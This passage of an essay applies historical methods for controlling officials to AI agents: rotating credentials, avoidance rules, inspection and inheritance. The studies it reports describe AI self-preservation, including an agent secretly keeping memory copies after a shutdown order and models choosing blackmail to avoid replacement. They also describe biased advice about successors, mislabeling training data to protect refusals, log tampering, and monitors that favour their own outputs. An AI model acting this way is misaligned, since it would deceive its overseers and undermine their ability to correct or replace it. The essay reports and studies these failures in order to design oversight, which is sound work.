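A principal may also fail to notice when an agent bargains badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. In the round that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel rounds in which each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. For items that sold in at least two rounds, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

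On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the gap between the two models might be larger between strangers or companies. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to its results, and urging the office shop's agent to be tougher also achieved little.

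### Affection, dependence and bargaining

These cases involve three kinds of tie between people and AI systems, and each causes a different problem for the principal.

| Tie | Example | Problem for the principal | What may happen with a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affection | Users who mourned GPT-4o | Removing the model causes grief and protest | People may miss the old model even if the new one is more capable |
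| Dependence in daily work | A creative business that used GPT-4o as a partner | Sudden removal disrupts people's work | People can adapt if they have time |
| Bargaining by clients | Employees who asked Claudius for discounts | The agent gives away the principal's money or authority | The same requests may work again if its training was similar |

Dependence in daily work is probably the easiest to deal with, because a business mainly needs time to test a replacement. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets large organizations and schools keep using some older models for a limited time while they adapt.

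More time may not help someone who wants one particular model. One user quoted by Lai called the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai found few posts about moving a companion to another service and concludes that users saw their companions as inseparable from OpenAI's system. The homemade versions of February 2026 suggest that some people were willing to try moving them. GPT-4o was still available through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers build software on its models, so people could still use the model without ChatGPT.

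Bargaining could lead to the other ties, though it does not by itself make an agent harder to remove. Customers who regularly get bargains have a reason to defend the shopkeeper, much as the friends of a Spanish judge in Lima had reason to defend him because he gave them the king's encomiendas. Anthropic reported no campaign to defend Claudius, and the employees who bargained with it were mostly playing.

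People whose income comes through an agent would have more to lose. Claudius once tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and backed down when someone pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone. *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, April 2026) described a shop where an agent called Luna did have that authority. Luna hired staff, set prices and dealt with suppliers, while human staff greeted customers and stocked the shelves. If another model replaced Luna, it would inherit staff and suppliers it had not chosen, some of whom might know the shop better than it did.

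## Applying rotation and avoidance to AI agents

Imagine a company that makes garden furniture and puts an AI agent in charge of its purchasing in January. The agent monitors stock, collects quotes, bargains with suppliers and places orders of up to $20,000 without asking anyone. By December it has logins to dozens of suppliers' websites and a long file of notes on which suppliers deliver late and which will lower a price under pressure. Warehouse staff take their questions to the agent, and the purchasing manager no longer knows many of the suppliers. She can still switch the agent off, but that would disrupt the business far more than it would have in February.

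The Qing court would have moved an official in this position to another county, but a manager can replace the parts of an AI agent one at a time. Zhu and Cai distinguish the model from its harness, the software that manages its instructions, memory and credentials. A company can therefore replace the model and still leave in place almost everything that made the agent hard to remove.

### What the company could replace

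The manager has at least five options, and each removes a different part of the agent's power base.

| What she replaces | What it removes from the power base | Working knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|
| The running session (the work now in progress) | Promises and pressure that built up in the current conversation | Details of unfinished talks that the agent never wrote down |
| Persistent memory | Private knowledge of suppliers and past deals | Delivery records, past prices and the reasons for earlier choices |
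| Credentials | Access to systems and money | Almost none, though orders in progress may stall |
| The model version | Habits that suppliers exploit or staff have grown fond of | Instructions and scripts written to suit the old model |
| The model's developer | The same habits, and the company's dependence on one developer | The same, plus staff's experience with that developer's models |

If an operator starts a fresh copy of the same model and gives it the old agent's notes and access keys, she has replaced only the session. This resembles a Mughal transfer, in which a noble took his household and troops to a new post, except that the agent stays in the same post.

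Memory is the hardest item to deal with. A successor without notes would have to ask the suppliers what they had agreed to, and the suppliers would profit from a wrong answer. A new magistrate questioning his clerks was in the same position. Passing on all the notes would avoid this, but the successor would then inherit its predecessor's preferences, including any that a persuasive salesperson had put there.

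The manager can at least read the file, so she could pass on facts she can check against invoices, such as prices and delivery dates, and hold back advice such as "always try this supplier first". The new agent would then have to reach its own conclusions. Sorting a year of notes this way takes time, and the manager may no longer know enough about the suppliers to do it well.

She also needs to control where the agent can store things. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an operator told an agent to shut down. The agent first copied its memory files to a public site, and when the operator asked it to remove them, it secretly kept another copy. This was one model in an invented scenario designed to find failures, so it is weak evidence of how often agents would do this, but it does show that erasing the official notes may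 not erase every copy.

Replacing the model can remove weaknesses that outsiders exploit, while the other changes leave them in place. If suppliers have learned that the agent gives way after a third request, a new session of the same model will too. A newer model from the same developer may have the same weakness, as happened with the two Claude agents that ran Anthropic's office shop. Switching developers is more likely to remove it, but the company would have to test everything again, and the new model would have weaknesses of its own.

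A company could rotate AI agents much more often than an empire rotated magistrates, because a new agent can read its predecessor's notes in minutes, while a magistrate needed years to learn his county. But this works only if the successor inherits the notes, which are part of what rotation should break up. A manager would do better to treat an agent's permissions, notes and model separately. She could end permissions every few weeks with little disruption, review the notes a few times a year, and change the model when she has a specific reason.

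### The arithmetic of expiry

Permissions should have the shortest rotation cycle because they accumulate without anyone intending it. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor describes an agent that sets up new employees and needs access to personnel files, payroll and several other systems. Each connection has its own key or account, and over time the agent gains more authority than its original job required. Katmor runs a company that sells products for managing such access, but the process he describes is plausible.

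Suppose the purchasing agent receives three new permissions a week, such as a login to a supplier's website or access to a shared folder. If none expires, it has 3 × 52 = 156 after a year. If each lasts for a limited time, the total stops growing once old permissions end as fast as new ones arrive:

$$\text{permissions held} = \text{new permissions per week} \times \text{weeks each one lasts}.$$

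With a two-week limit, the agent holds about 3 × 2 = 6 at any time, however long it stays in the job.

This result assumes that nobody renews any permissions. In practice, the manager will get a reminder that a login is about to expire, and the easiest response is to extend it. The next table shows what happens if she renews a fixed share of the permissions that come up for renewal each time.

| Share renewed at each expiry | Average life of a permission | Held after one year |
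|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 weeks | 6 |
| 50% | 4 weeks | 12 |
| 90% | 20 weeks | about 56, on the way to 60 |
| 100% | No end | 156 |

A 90% renewal rate undoes most of the benefit and makes careful review harder. Once the agent holds 60 permissions, 30 of them expire every week, so the manager faces 30 decisions a week instead of three. She will probably spend less time on each and approve even more of them. A limit on renewals would prevent this. If she can extend each permission no more than three times, it lasts at most eight weeks before someone has to request it again and give a reason. The agent then never holds more than 24 permissions.

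The count also gives every permission equal weight, although the right to pay invoices matters far more than the right to view a catalog. Expiry does not undo what the agent did while it had access, so a three-year contract with a timber supplier remains in force after the agent's login expires. Still, companies can use expiry without judging the agent's character, and it would also remove access from dormant agents they forget to shut down.

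### Standards for agent identity

To revoke permissions reliably, a company must know which agent holds them. In the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) might help. They mostly ask questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, how companies should issue and revoke its keys, and how they can give an agent the least access it needs when they cannot fully predict what it will do.

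Whether a purchasing agent keeps one identity or gets a new one for each order bears directly on rotation. With a fixed identity, an auditor can follow the agent's actions through the whole year, but permissions can also accumulate under that identity. With a separate identity for each order, permissions can end with the order, but it is harder to notice that one supplier has won every contract since March. A company could get both benefits by keeping a permanent record of which agent handled each order while letting the access expire.

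Booth and colleagues would build on existing standards such as OAuth and SCIM. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password, and SCIM can create and remove accounts across many systems at once. They would begin with agents inside organizations and leave out those from untrusted outside sources, so the project would cover the furniture company's agent but not an unknown supplier's agent that bargains with it. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received over 600 formal responses.

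*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) makes more detailed recommendations. Employees of companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta wrote this draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It recommends that every credential expire, usually after a short time. It calls static API keys, which programs often keep for years, an "antipattern", a common practice that engineers should avoid. It also recommends keeping credentials out of the language model's reach, so that nobody can trick the model into revealing them. By September 2026, one of the task force's working groups had adopted the draft and replaced it with a version under a new name.

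These engineers use "rotation" to mean automatically giving an agent a new credential before the old one expires. Unlike Qing rotation, which moved officials between posts, this leaves the agent in place. It limits the damage from theft, because a stolen credential soon stops working, but it doesn't shorten the agent's own access. The purchasing agent could get a new credential every hour and still keep the same permission all year. A two-week limit therefore has to apply to the permission as well as the credential.

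Each renewal gives the company a chance to check the agent. Kasselman and colleagues suggest checking its software, the environment it runs in and its operational state. They leave open how a company should turn a task into a list of permissions, and much of the unnecessary access probably begins there. A renewal system can confirm that the purchasing agent is genuine and running on the right server, yet still renew its access to a supplier the company stopped using in June. Someone has to add a check on whether the job still requires the access.

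### How models reacted to replacement

Rotation could also create a danger if agents act against the people who plan to replace them. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, describes Anthropic's 2025 tests of 16 models from several developers for what it called agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions that an AI agent chooses in pursuit of its goals. In the best-known scenario, a model had access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair.

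The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model only two real options, accepting replacement or blackmailing the engineer. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most models took actions that led to an executive's death.

These rates don't predict what a purchasing agent would do at the end of its year. Anthropic pointed out that it had deliberately removed options a real agent usually has, such as objecting to its manager. But the setting somewhat resembles ordinary work, since a purchasing agent also reads company email and could learn there of its replacement before anyone told it.

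According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every later Claude model, starting with Haiku 4.5, has had a perfect score on the test, meaning it never resorted to blackmail. A longer account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, explains how training produced the change. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs across three tests of this kind. Training it on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

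A very different set of examples worked equally well with far less text. In these, a person asked for advice on an ethical problem and the AI gave a thoughtful answer. Kutasov and colleagues prefer this method because training on near copies of a test can improve the score without improving behavior elsewhere. Their example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had trained on scenarios close to the test and almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did.

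Sonnet 4.5's good score may also have depended on recognizing the test. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of knowing it was being evaluated. That is still far below 96%, so the training had a real effect, but later models' perfect scores could also be somewhat inflated.

### Asking an agent about its successor

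Most agents will never have a chance to blackmail anyone. A purchasing agent is much more likely to give biased advice, especially since buying software may be part of its job. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models for this:

1. They told a model that it was the system in use and showed it test scores for itself and a possible replacement. The replacement was always better on average, by up to five percentage points.
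2. They asked whether the company should switch.
3. They presented the same scores again, but told the model that it was the replacement.

A model counted as biased in a scenario if it advised keeping the old system when it was the old system, and switching when it was the new one. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models were biased more than 40% of the time. Grok 4 Fast had the highest rate, at 77.7%, and GPT-5.2 had 61.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5%.

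The models may have been playing the role they were given. To see which role distorted the advice more, Migliarini and colleagues asked each model to judge as an outsider. The models' advice as the replacement mostly agreed with their outside judgment, but the most biased models' advice as the old system did not. As the old system, a model often raised switching costs that nobody had mentioned, but it dismissed those costs when it was the replacement. It makes little difference to the manager whether this was self-preservation or acting, because the advice would mislead her either way.

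The bias was strongest when the new system was only slightly better, and it shrank as the gap grew. It was also weaker when the successor seemed more similar to the old system. When Migliarini and colleagues told two versions of Qwen3-30B that the new model was a fine-tuned version of the old one (the same model with some further training), the rate of bias fell by 8.7 points in one and 16.5 in the other. In a test with real models and their published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%, although Claude had the better scores. A company that relies on such advice will tend to choose the replacement most like its current system.

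Sonnet 4.5 had a different problem. It agreed to give way to nearly any competitor, including some with lower scores. Migliarini and colleagues suspect that safety training had made it too deferential. This is plausible, because Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like its replacement tests. They were also the only Claude models that Migliarini and colleagues studied. Their low rates may therefore come from that training, and are weak evidence about other Claude models. An agent that always agrees to leave is easier to remove, but its advice on when to leave is also worthless.

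### Retirement without deletion

Anthropic has also tried to make replacement less threatening. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists harmful attempts to avoid shutdown among the risks of retiring models. It says that in tests, Claude Opus 4 objected most strongly to being replaced when its successor would not share its values. The model preferred to argue its case by ethical means but turned to harmful ones when it had no other options.

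The company promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview models when it retires them and record their preferences, though it does not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users who had come to value particular models.

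Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to it and that programmers can apply for access. The model had asked for somewhere to publish its thoughts, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, and staff review each post before publishing it. The company has not promised the same for other models, because each model it keeps running adds to the cost.

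None of this gives Opus 3 much of a power base. A retired model can write essays without a login to anyone's purchasing system. Similarly, Cassius Dio's adviser wanted governors to return to private life after their terms. But popularity did help Opus 3, which Anthropic chose partly because many people loved it. The furniture company could likewise keep an old agent available for questions, as long as it had revoked the agent's keys.

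Anthropic's promise to keep a model's weights applies regardless of how the model has behaved, so it cannot work as a reward for good conduct. At most, it reduces what a model might treat as at stake. Its effect on behavior is unknown because Anthropic changed its training in the same period and has not published a test of the promise alone.

### Whether to hide the date

Not telling the agent when it will go may not prevent trouble. In the model of the New England governors, a governor who doesn't know which year will be his last may leave land alone to protect the income he expects from staying. Myerson's governors also behave well for the sake of later rewards. The purchasing agent receives no income, and we know of nothing that a company could promise an AI agent for next year that would work in the same way.

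The agent might still act as though it had something to lose. It could be trying to finish its task, in which case an uncertain date might make matters worse by giving it a reason to guard against replacement all year. It could also be imitating fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude took the blackmail scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in that story to act. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The training didn't change what the model stood to gain or lose, which suggests that better training would help more than a well-chosen dismissal date. None of these experiments compared a fixed date with an uncertain one, so we don't know which works better.

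A deadline can cause harm even if the agent has no interest in its own future. If the manager tells it to spend as little as possible before December 31, it could save $30,000 by letting the stock of timber run down, leaving its successor to pay $40,000 for urgent deliveries in January. Replacing the agent by surprise would not prevent this, because the instruction alone is enough to cause it. The manager should instead count the stock and contracts the agent hands over as part of its results.

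Hiding the date from the agent is also difficult in practice. The staff who work with the agent need notice, as the users who lost GPT-4o did, and an agent that reads their email may find out anyway.

Unannounced practice runs would be more useful. On a random day, the manager could have a different agent do the purchasing, using only the approved notes and newly issued permissions. If the substitute cannot find an open order or log in to an important supplier's site, she finds out while the usual agent is still available. The exercise would make the usual agent easier to remove, whatever its motives, and staff would get used to working without it.

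### What counts as home

An AI agent has no family or native province, but some systems and people can strengthen its position the way an official's relatives strengthened his. We can define the agent's home as any system that sets the agent's access, budget or training, together with the clients it has served for a long time. A rule of avoidance would then forbid assigning the agent to those systems or clients, even when the assignment looks convenient.

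| Forbidden assignment | Reason | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approving its own permissions or raising its own spending limit | It could expand its own access | Urgent orders may wait for a person |
| Buying the AI service it runs on, or comparing its possible successors | Many models favor the system already in use | Someone else has to learn that market |
| Grading records that developers will use to train it or its successors | It could influence what later models become | Human graders are slow and expensive |
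| Renewing contracts with suppliers it has dealt with all year | It may repeat old favors or mistakes | A second buyer has to study each account |

The rule that an agent may not approve its own access is the easiest to justify. Under Kasselman and colleagues' proposal, a separate authorization server decides what an agent may do, and a click or a chat message is not enough to grant access. This would have helped in Anthropic's office shop, where the agent came to believe it had a new chief executive because of an unsupported claim about a vote. The rule would slow the purchasing agent only when it needed something beyond its normal limits.

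Without this ban, frequent rotation would achieve little, just as frequent moves did not solve the problem of Indian officials serving in their home states. A company could start a new session every morning, but a spending limit offers no protection if each session can raise its own limit.

The evidence on training comes from an experiment by Lynch and colleagues. They gave models records in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the AI had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the researchers said that developers would use records with this label to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When they said that developers would train against the "compliant" label instead, it was wrong 3.3% of the time. The records were the same, so the difference came from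 how the model expected developers to use the label.

Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels, but this does not show that they are more reliable in general, because Lynch and colleagues had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to consider right, such as refusing to help with mass surveillance, and did not search equally for subjects that other models might care about. A clearer definition of "non-compliant" and an option to decline each reduced the errors, but neither eliminated them. The developer would unknowingly have mislabeled training data, even if many people would sympathize with the model's values here.

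This part of the rule would also be the most burdensome. AI companies already use models to grade and supervise other models because there are too many records for people to read. A developer could let its models grade most records, but not those that would change traits the models might defend. Someone would have to know which traits those are, however. Lynch and colleagues found this problem only because they happened to notice odd labels while reviewing other tests.

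Agents that serve the same clients for a long time should face a looser rule, because local knowledge is valuable. Local officials in India did better where voters could read about their work and complain, and suppliers' prices and delivery dates are fairly easy to check. The purchasing agent could therefore keep handling routine orders from suppliers it knows. A person or a different agent would take over when a contract comes up for renewal or someone complains about a supplier.

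A company with two purchasing agents could also swap their supplier lists every six months. This would help if the agents ran on different models and kept separate notes. If they were copies of one model and shared their notes, each supplier would in effect be dealing with the same buyer as before.

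## Applying inspection and non-inheritance to AI agents

A similar problem arises when one copy of a model inspects another. The furniture company will probably want AI to do some of the inspecting, because its purchasing agent does more in a day than the manager can read. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 recorded steps a day, each a search, a message or an order. If the manager spends a minute on each step, checking one day's work takes her about 33 hours.

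In other ways she is much better off than the Council of the Indies, which learned about events in Lima years late, from witnesses whom the judges could pay or punish. Her software can record every step as it happens, so she can check orders the week they are placed. She can also repeat a situation, which no king could do with a governor. If she suspects the agent of favoring a timber supplier, she can show a copy of it the same three quotes a hundred times and swap the suppliers' names in half of the runs. If the agent's choice follows the name instead of the price, she knows it favors that supplier, whatever its motives.

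Such tests work less well if the model can tell them from real work, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently could. Inspection can also be too slow. The agent that erased PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so even a same-day check would have come too late. Inspection suits misconduct that continues for a while or that the company can reverse. For anything else, a person has to approve the step in advance.

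### Models that favor their own work

An AI inspector may overrate work that resembles its own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues tested this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series. Each model answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written which.

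A model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. The researchers therefore compared its ranking with the other seven models' rankings of the same answer:

$$\text{self-preference} = \text{average rank from the other models} - \text{rank from the answer's author}.$$

If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the score is 2. All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, at 2.94, and Qwen 3.8 27B the lowest, at 0.32. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.97, which is close to the highest it could have got, because the other models already ranked its answers about second and it nearly always ranked them first.

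Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so we don't know whose rankings are best. But the models cannot all be right about themselves, because the average place in a list of eight is 4.5, and the paper's figures imply that the models ranked themselves 3.4 on average.

Hiding the authors' names does little to reduce the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias became slightly weaker, by 0.09 places. The models were probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. A list of grading criteria also made little difference to the bias.

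Models also favor answers from other models in their own lineage, meaning a family of models that share a developer, starting weights or training data. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four older lineages and never let a model judge its own answers. An answer received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its own lineage than from the other judges.

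Much of this self-preference seems to come from familiarity, because controlling for how predictable each judge found the text shrank the effect by 61%. But familiarity probably doesn't explain all of it. When *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the most predictable answers, judges still favored their own on a coding test, although the preference almost disappeared on a medical one.

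The order of the answers affected the judge's choice more than lineage did. When Awuni and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers, the judge picked a different winner in 55% of the pairs tested. An inspector that compares quotes should therefore see each pair in both orders.

Ranking answers is different from looking for misconduct, but an inspector that finds the agent's style convincing may accept a weak excuse for an expensive order. Nor should the agent inspect itself in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rate an action they have just taken as safer or more correct than when they judge it afresh.

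### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Suppose the purchasing agent places 50 improper orders in a year, each time passing over a cheaper quote for no good reason. An inspector checks a random 10% of all orders and recognizes an improper one 80% of the time. Each improper order then has a 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% chance of discovery, and the chance that the inspector catches at least one is

$$1 - 0.92^{50} \approx 98\%.$$

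One discovery may be enough, because the manager can then look for others. But the inspector may share the agent's blind spot. For example, both might treat a long relationship with a supplier as a good reason to pay more, so the inspector would approve every such order it reads. If there is a 30% chance of a shared blind spot, the chance of at least one discovery falls to 0.7 × 98%, or about 69%.

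| Inspection | Chance of catching at least one improper order |
|---|---|
| An AI inspector checks 10% and has no shared blind spot | 98% |
| The same inspector has a 30% chance of a shared blind spot | 69% |
| It has the same 30% chance but checks every order | 70% |
| It checks 10%, and a person separately checks 1% | 79% |
| Two AI inspectors with unrelated blind spots each check 10% | 90% |

Checking ten times as many orders adds only one percentage point, because an inspector with the blind spot misses the problem every time. A person who reads one order in a hundred adds ten points, assuming she doesn't share the blind spot and recognizes improper orders as often as the AI does. That is optimistic if she no longer knows the suppliers.

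Random checks are also reliable only when there are many improper orders to find. If there were only five, an inspector with no blind spot would have a 34% chance of catching at least one. A single corrupt contract would have an 8% chance of being caught. The manager should have every large contract checked and use random checks only for routine orders.

### How different two inspectors really are

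The manager might hope to get the 90% result by buying her second inspector from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested something close to this by having 15 models judge the same true and false claims. The chance that two models both accept a false claim is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. The correlation $\rho$ measures how far their errors coincide. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and higher if they tend to make the same mistakes.

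Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity in two ways. With one method, pairing models from different lineages lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The next table uses these correlations with invented error rates to show how this can happen. In every row, the agent's own model accepts 20% of false claims.

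| Inspector | False claims it accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different lineage, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different lineage, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| Same lineage, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |

Switching to a weaker inspector from another lineage loses most of the benefit. The manager should first look for models that are good at checking purchases, and choose one from a different lineage if the candidates are about equally accurate. Choosing a different lineage would also reduce the favoritism between models of the same lineage.

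Adding more inspectors helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven lineages decide whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth about

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have done this less than once. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so on some of those items the models may have had a defensible minority view.

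Another experiment, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), found that ten judges were worth only 3.5 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training, and at 0.24 on average between different models. Using different models therefore helps, but many of their errors still coincide. In China, barring an auditor from his hometown might be enough to prevent leniency, but no equally simple ban exists for AI inspectors, probably because developers train their models on much of the same text.

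The manager can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, each has made a mistake. In the models' written answers, this check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the test. It cannot catch an error when both inspectors consistently agree on the same wrong answer.

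### Ministers who controlled what the ruler saw

Even an accurate inspector will miss misconduct if the agent controls what the inspector reads. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws on Chinese history to describe how a ruler can keep the right to decide while the people who prepare his decisions gain the power to determine them.

Zhao Gao, chancellor under the Qin dynasty, brought a deer before the Second Emperor in 207 BC and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, some kept quiet, and some said it was a deer. Zhao later had those who said it was a deer prosecuted, according to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century afterwards. The emperor could see the deer for himself, but he could no longer rely on his officials to contradict Zhao about things he couldn't see.

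The Tang case began after An Lushan's revolt, when emperors wanted to send orders to their generals faster than the civil service could. They gave the job to palace eunuchs, who gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor read first. The eunuchs could then influence his decisions without forging anything, because news of a famine could not affect his decision to approve a campaign if it reached him afterward.

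The founder of the Ming dynasty abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep power in his own hands, which left emperors with more paperwork than one man could handle. Secretaries began attaching a slip with a suggested reply to each document. The emperor could approve the suggestion in red ink or write his own reply, but approving was much quicker because rejecting a suggestion meant working through the whole matter himself.

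The purchasing agent could gain power in the second and third ways without planning to, because it chooses which quotes the manager sees and writes the recommendation she approves with a click. The Qin case fits less well, because Zhao ruled by fear. Niu compares the case to training that rewards a model for agreeing with people, but a model that flatters the manager is more like the frightened officials than like Zhao.

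### A test with ten countries

Niu also looks for signs of the trap in modern governments, using data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. For each country and year, Niu checks whether a public database of AI failures recorded any incident, and compares this with the country's score the year before on a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1.

When a country's score rose by 0.1, the chance of a recorded incident fell by about 10 percentage points. This estimate uses 80 observations and is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold. A second method gave a clearer result but could be applied to only six countries, because the other four had incidents either every year or never. Among countries with at least one incident, the index was not clearly related to the number of incidents.

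Niu acknowledges that the pattern would look the same whether digital governments had fewer failures or concealed them better. The database also depends on press coverage. More fundamentally, the index measures online services, while the theory is about officials who rely on AI to select and draft what they read. The test therefore adds little to the historical argument.

A Dutch scandal is a more persuasive example. The tax authority used an algorithm to identify possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, and the algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials could in theory review each file, but in practice the algorithm's label was almost impossible to overcome. The harm built up for a long time before the public recognized it.

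### Records the agent did not write

The manager needs sources of information that don't pass through the agent. The bank can tell her what the company paid, the suppliers have their own invoices, and the warehouse can count the timber. An inspector that compares these with the agent's weekly report can find false statements without judging how convincing the report is. The agent's activity log counts as such a source only if separate software writes it and the agent cannot change it. Some of the OpenAI agents that cheated on a hacking test also tampered with logs.

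Independent records should include what the agent left out. Niu proposes that AI systems save a list of the material they found but did not use, with a short reason for each exclusion. The furniture company's list would include every quote that arrived, whether the agent showed it to the manager and, if not, why. She might discover that the agent rejects most quotes from new suppliers as "incomplete", even though each rejection could look reasonable by itself. The list of quotes should come from the mail system, and an inspector should treat the agent's reasons as claims to check.

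Niu would also require someone to write a case against an important draft before anyone approves it, and would make the approver record a reason. Either step would have made a Ming emperor's approval more meaningful, but both take time, so the manager should probably reserve them for large contracts. A quicker measure is to give suppliers and staff a way to write to a person without the agent being able to read their messages, much as the Spanish king's subjects could write to him directly.

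### What an agent can leave to its successor

When a Mamluk amir died, his revenue grant was supposed to return to the sultan. Under a similar rule for AI agents, everything a retiring agent holds would return to its principal, who would decide what the successor receives. An agent can leave at least five things behind.

| What it leaves | How a successor gets it | What the manager can check |
|---|---|---|
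| Memory | It reads the old agent's notes | The notes, if she has time to read them |
| Credentials | It uses logins that nobody revoked or let expire | The list of active logins |
| Clients | Suppliers continue the relationship | Written agreements, but perhaps not informal expectations |
| Instructions | It follows rules and scripts the old agent wrote | The text, though the reason for a rule may be missing |
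| Training data | A developer trains it on the old agent's output | The text, but not always its effect |

Instructions that one agent leaves for the next deserve more care than they usually get. A company may well ask a retiring agent to write a guide for its successor, since the retiring agent knows the job best. A line such as "do not ask Hansen Timber for quotes" could reflect three late deliveries or one bad conversation, and the new agent will probably obey it either way. A manager should treat the guide as a proposal and ask for evidence before adopting a rule.

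Training data is harder to check, because a model can pass on a trait through text that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method:

1. They told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982".
2. They trained a second model, the student, on the teacher's numbers.
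3. They asked the student about its favorite animal. It sometimes chose cats, and could even answer in the teacher's style: "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. It generally required the teacher and student to start from the same model. A preference for cats is harmless, but someone reading the numbers would not have detected it, and might not detect a worse trait either.

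The 2026 paper links the effect to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If that is right, developers who retrain a whole model may have less to worry about. OpenAI does not reveal how its training service works, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA explains the original results.

Whether models are related seems to matter more for this kind of inheritance than for inspection. A developer could reduce such inheritance by taking training data from an unrelated model, but two unrelated inspectors may still make many of the same mistakes.

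### Models that help make the next models

Egypt's mamluks came to control the recruitment and training of their own successors. People at AI developers still decide which models to train and which to release, but models now do much of the work between those two decisions.

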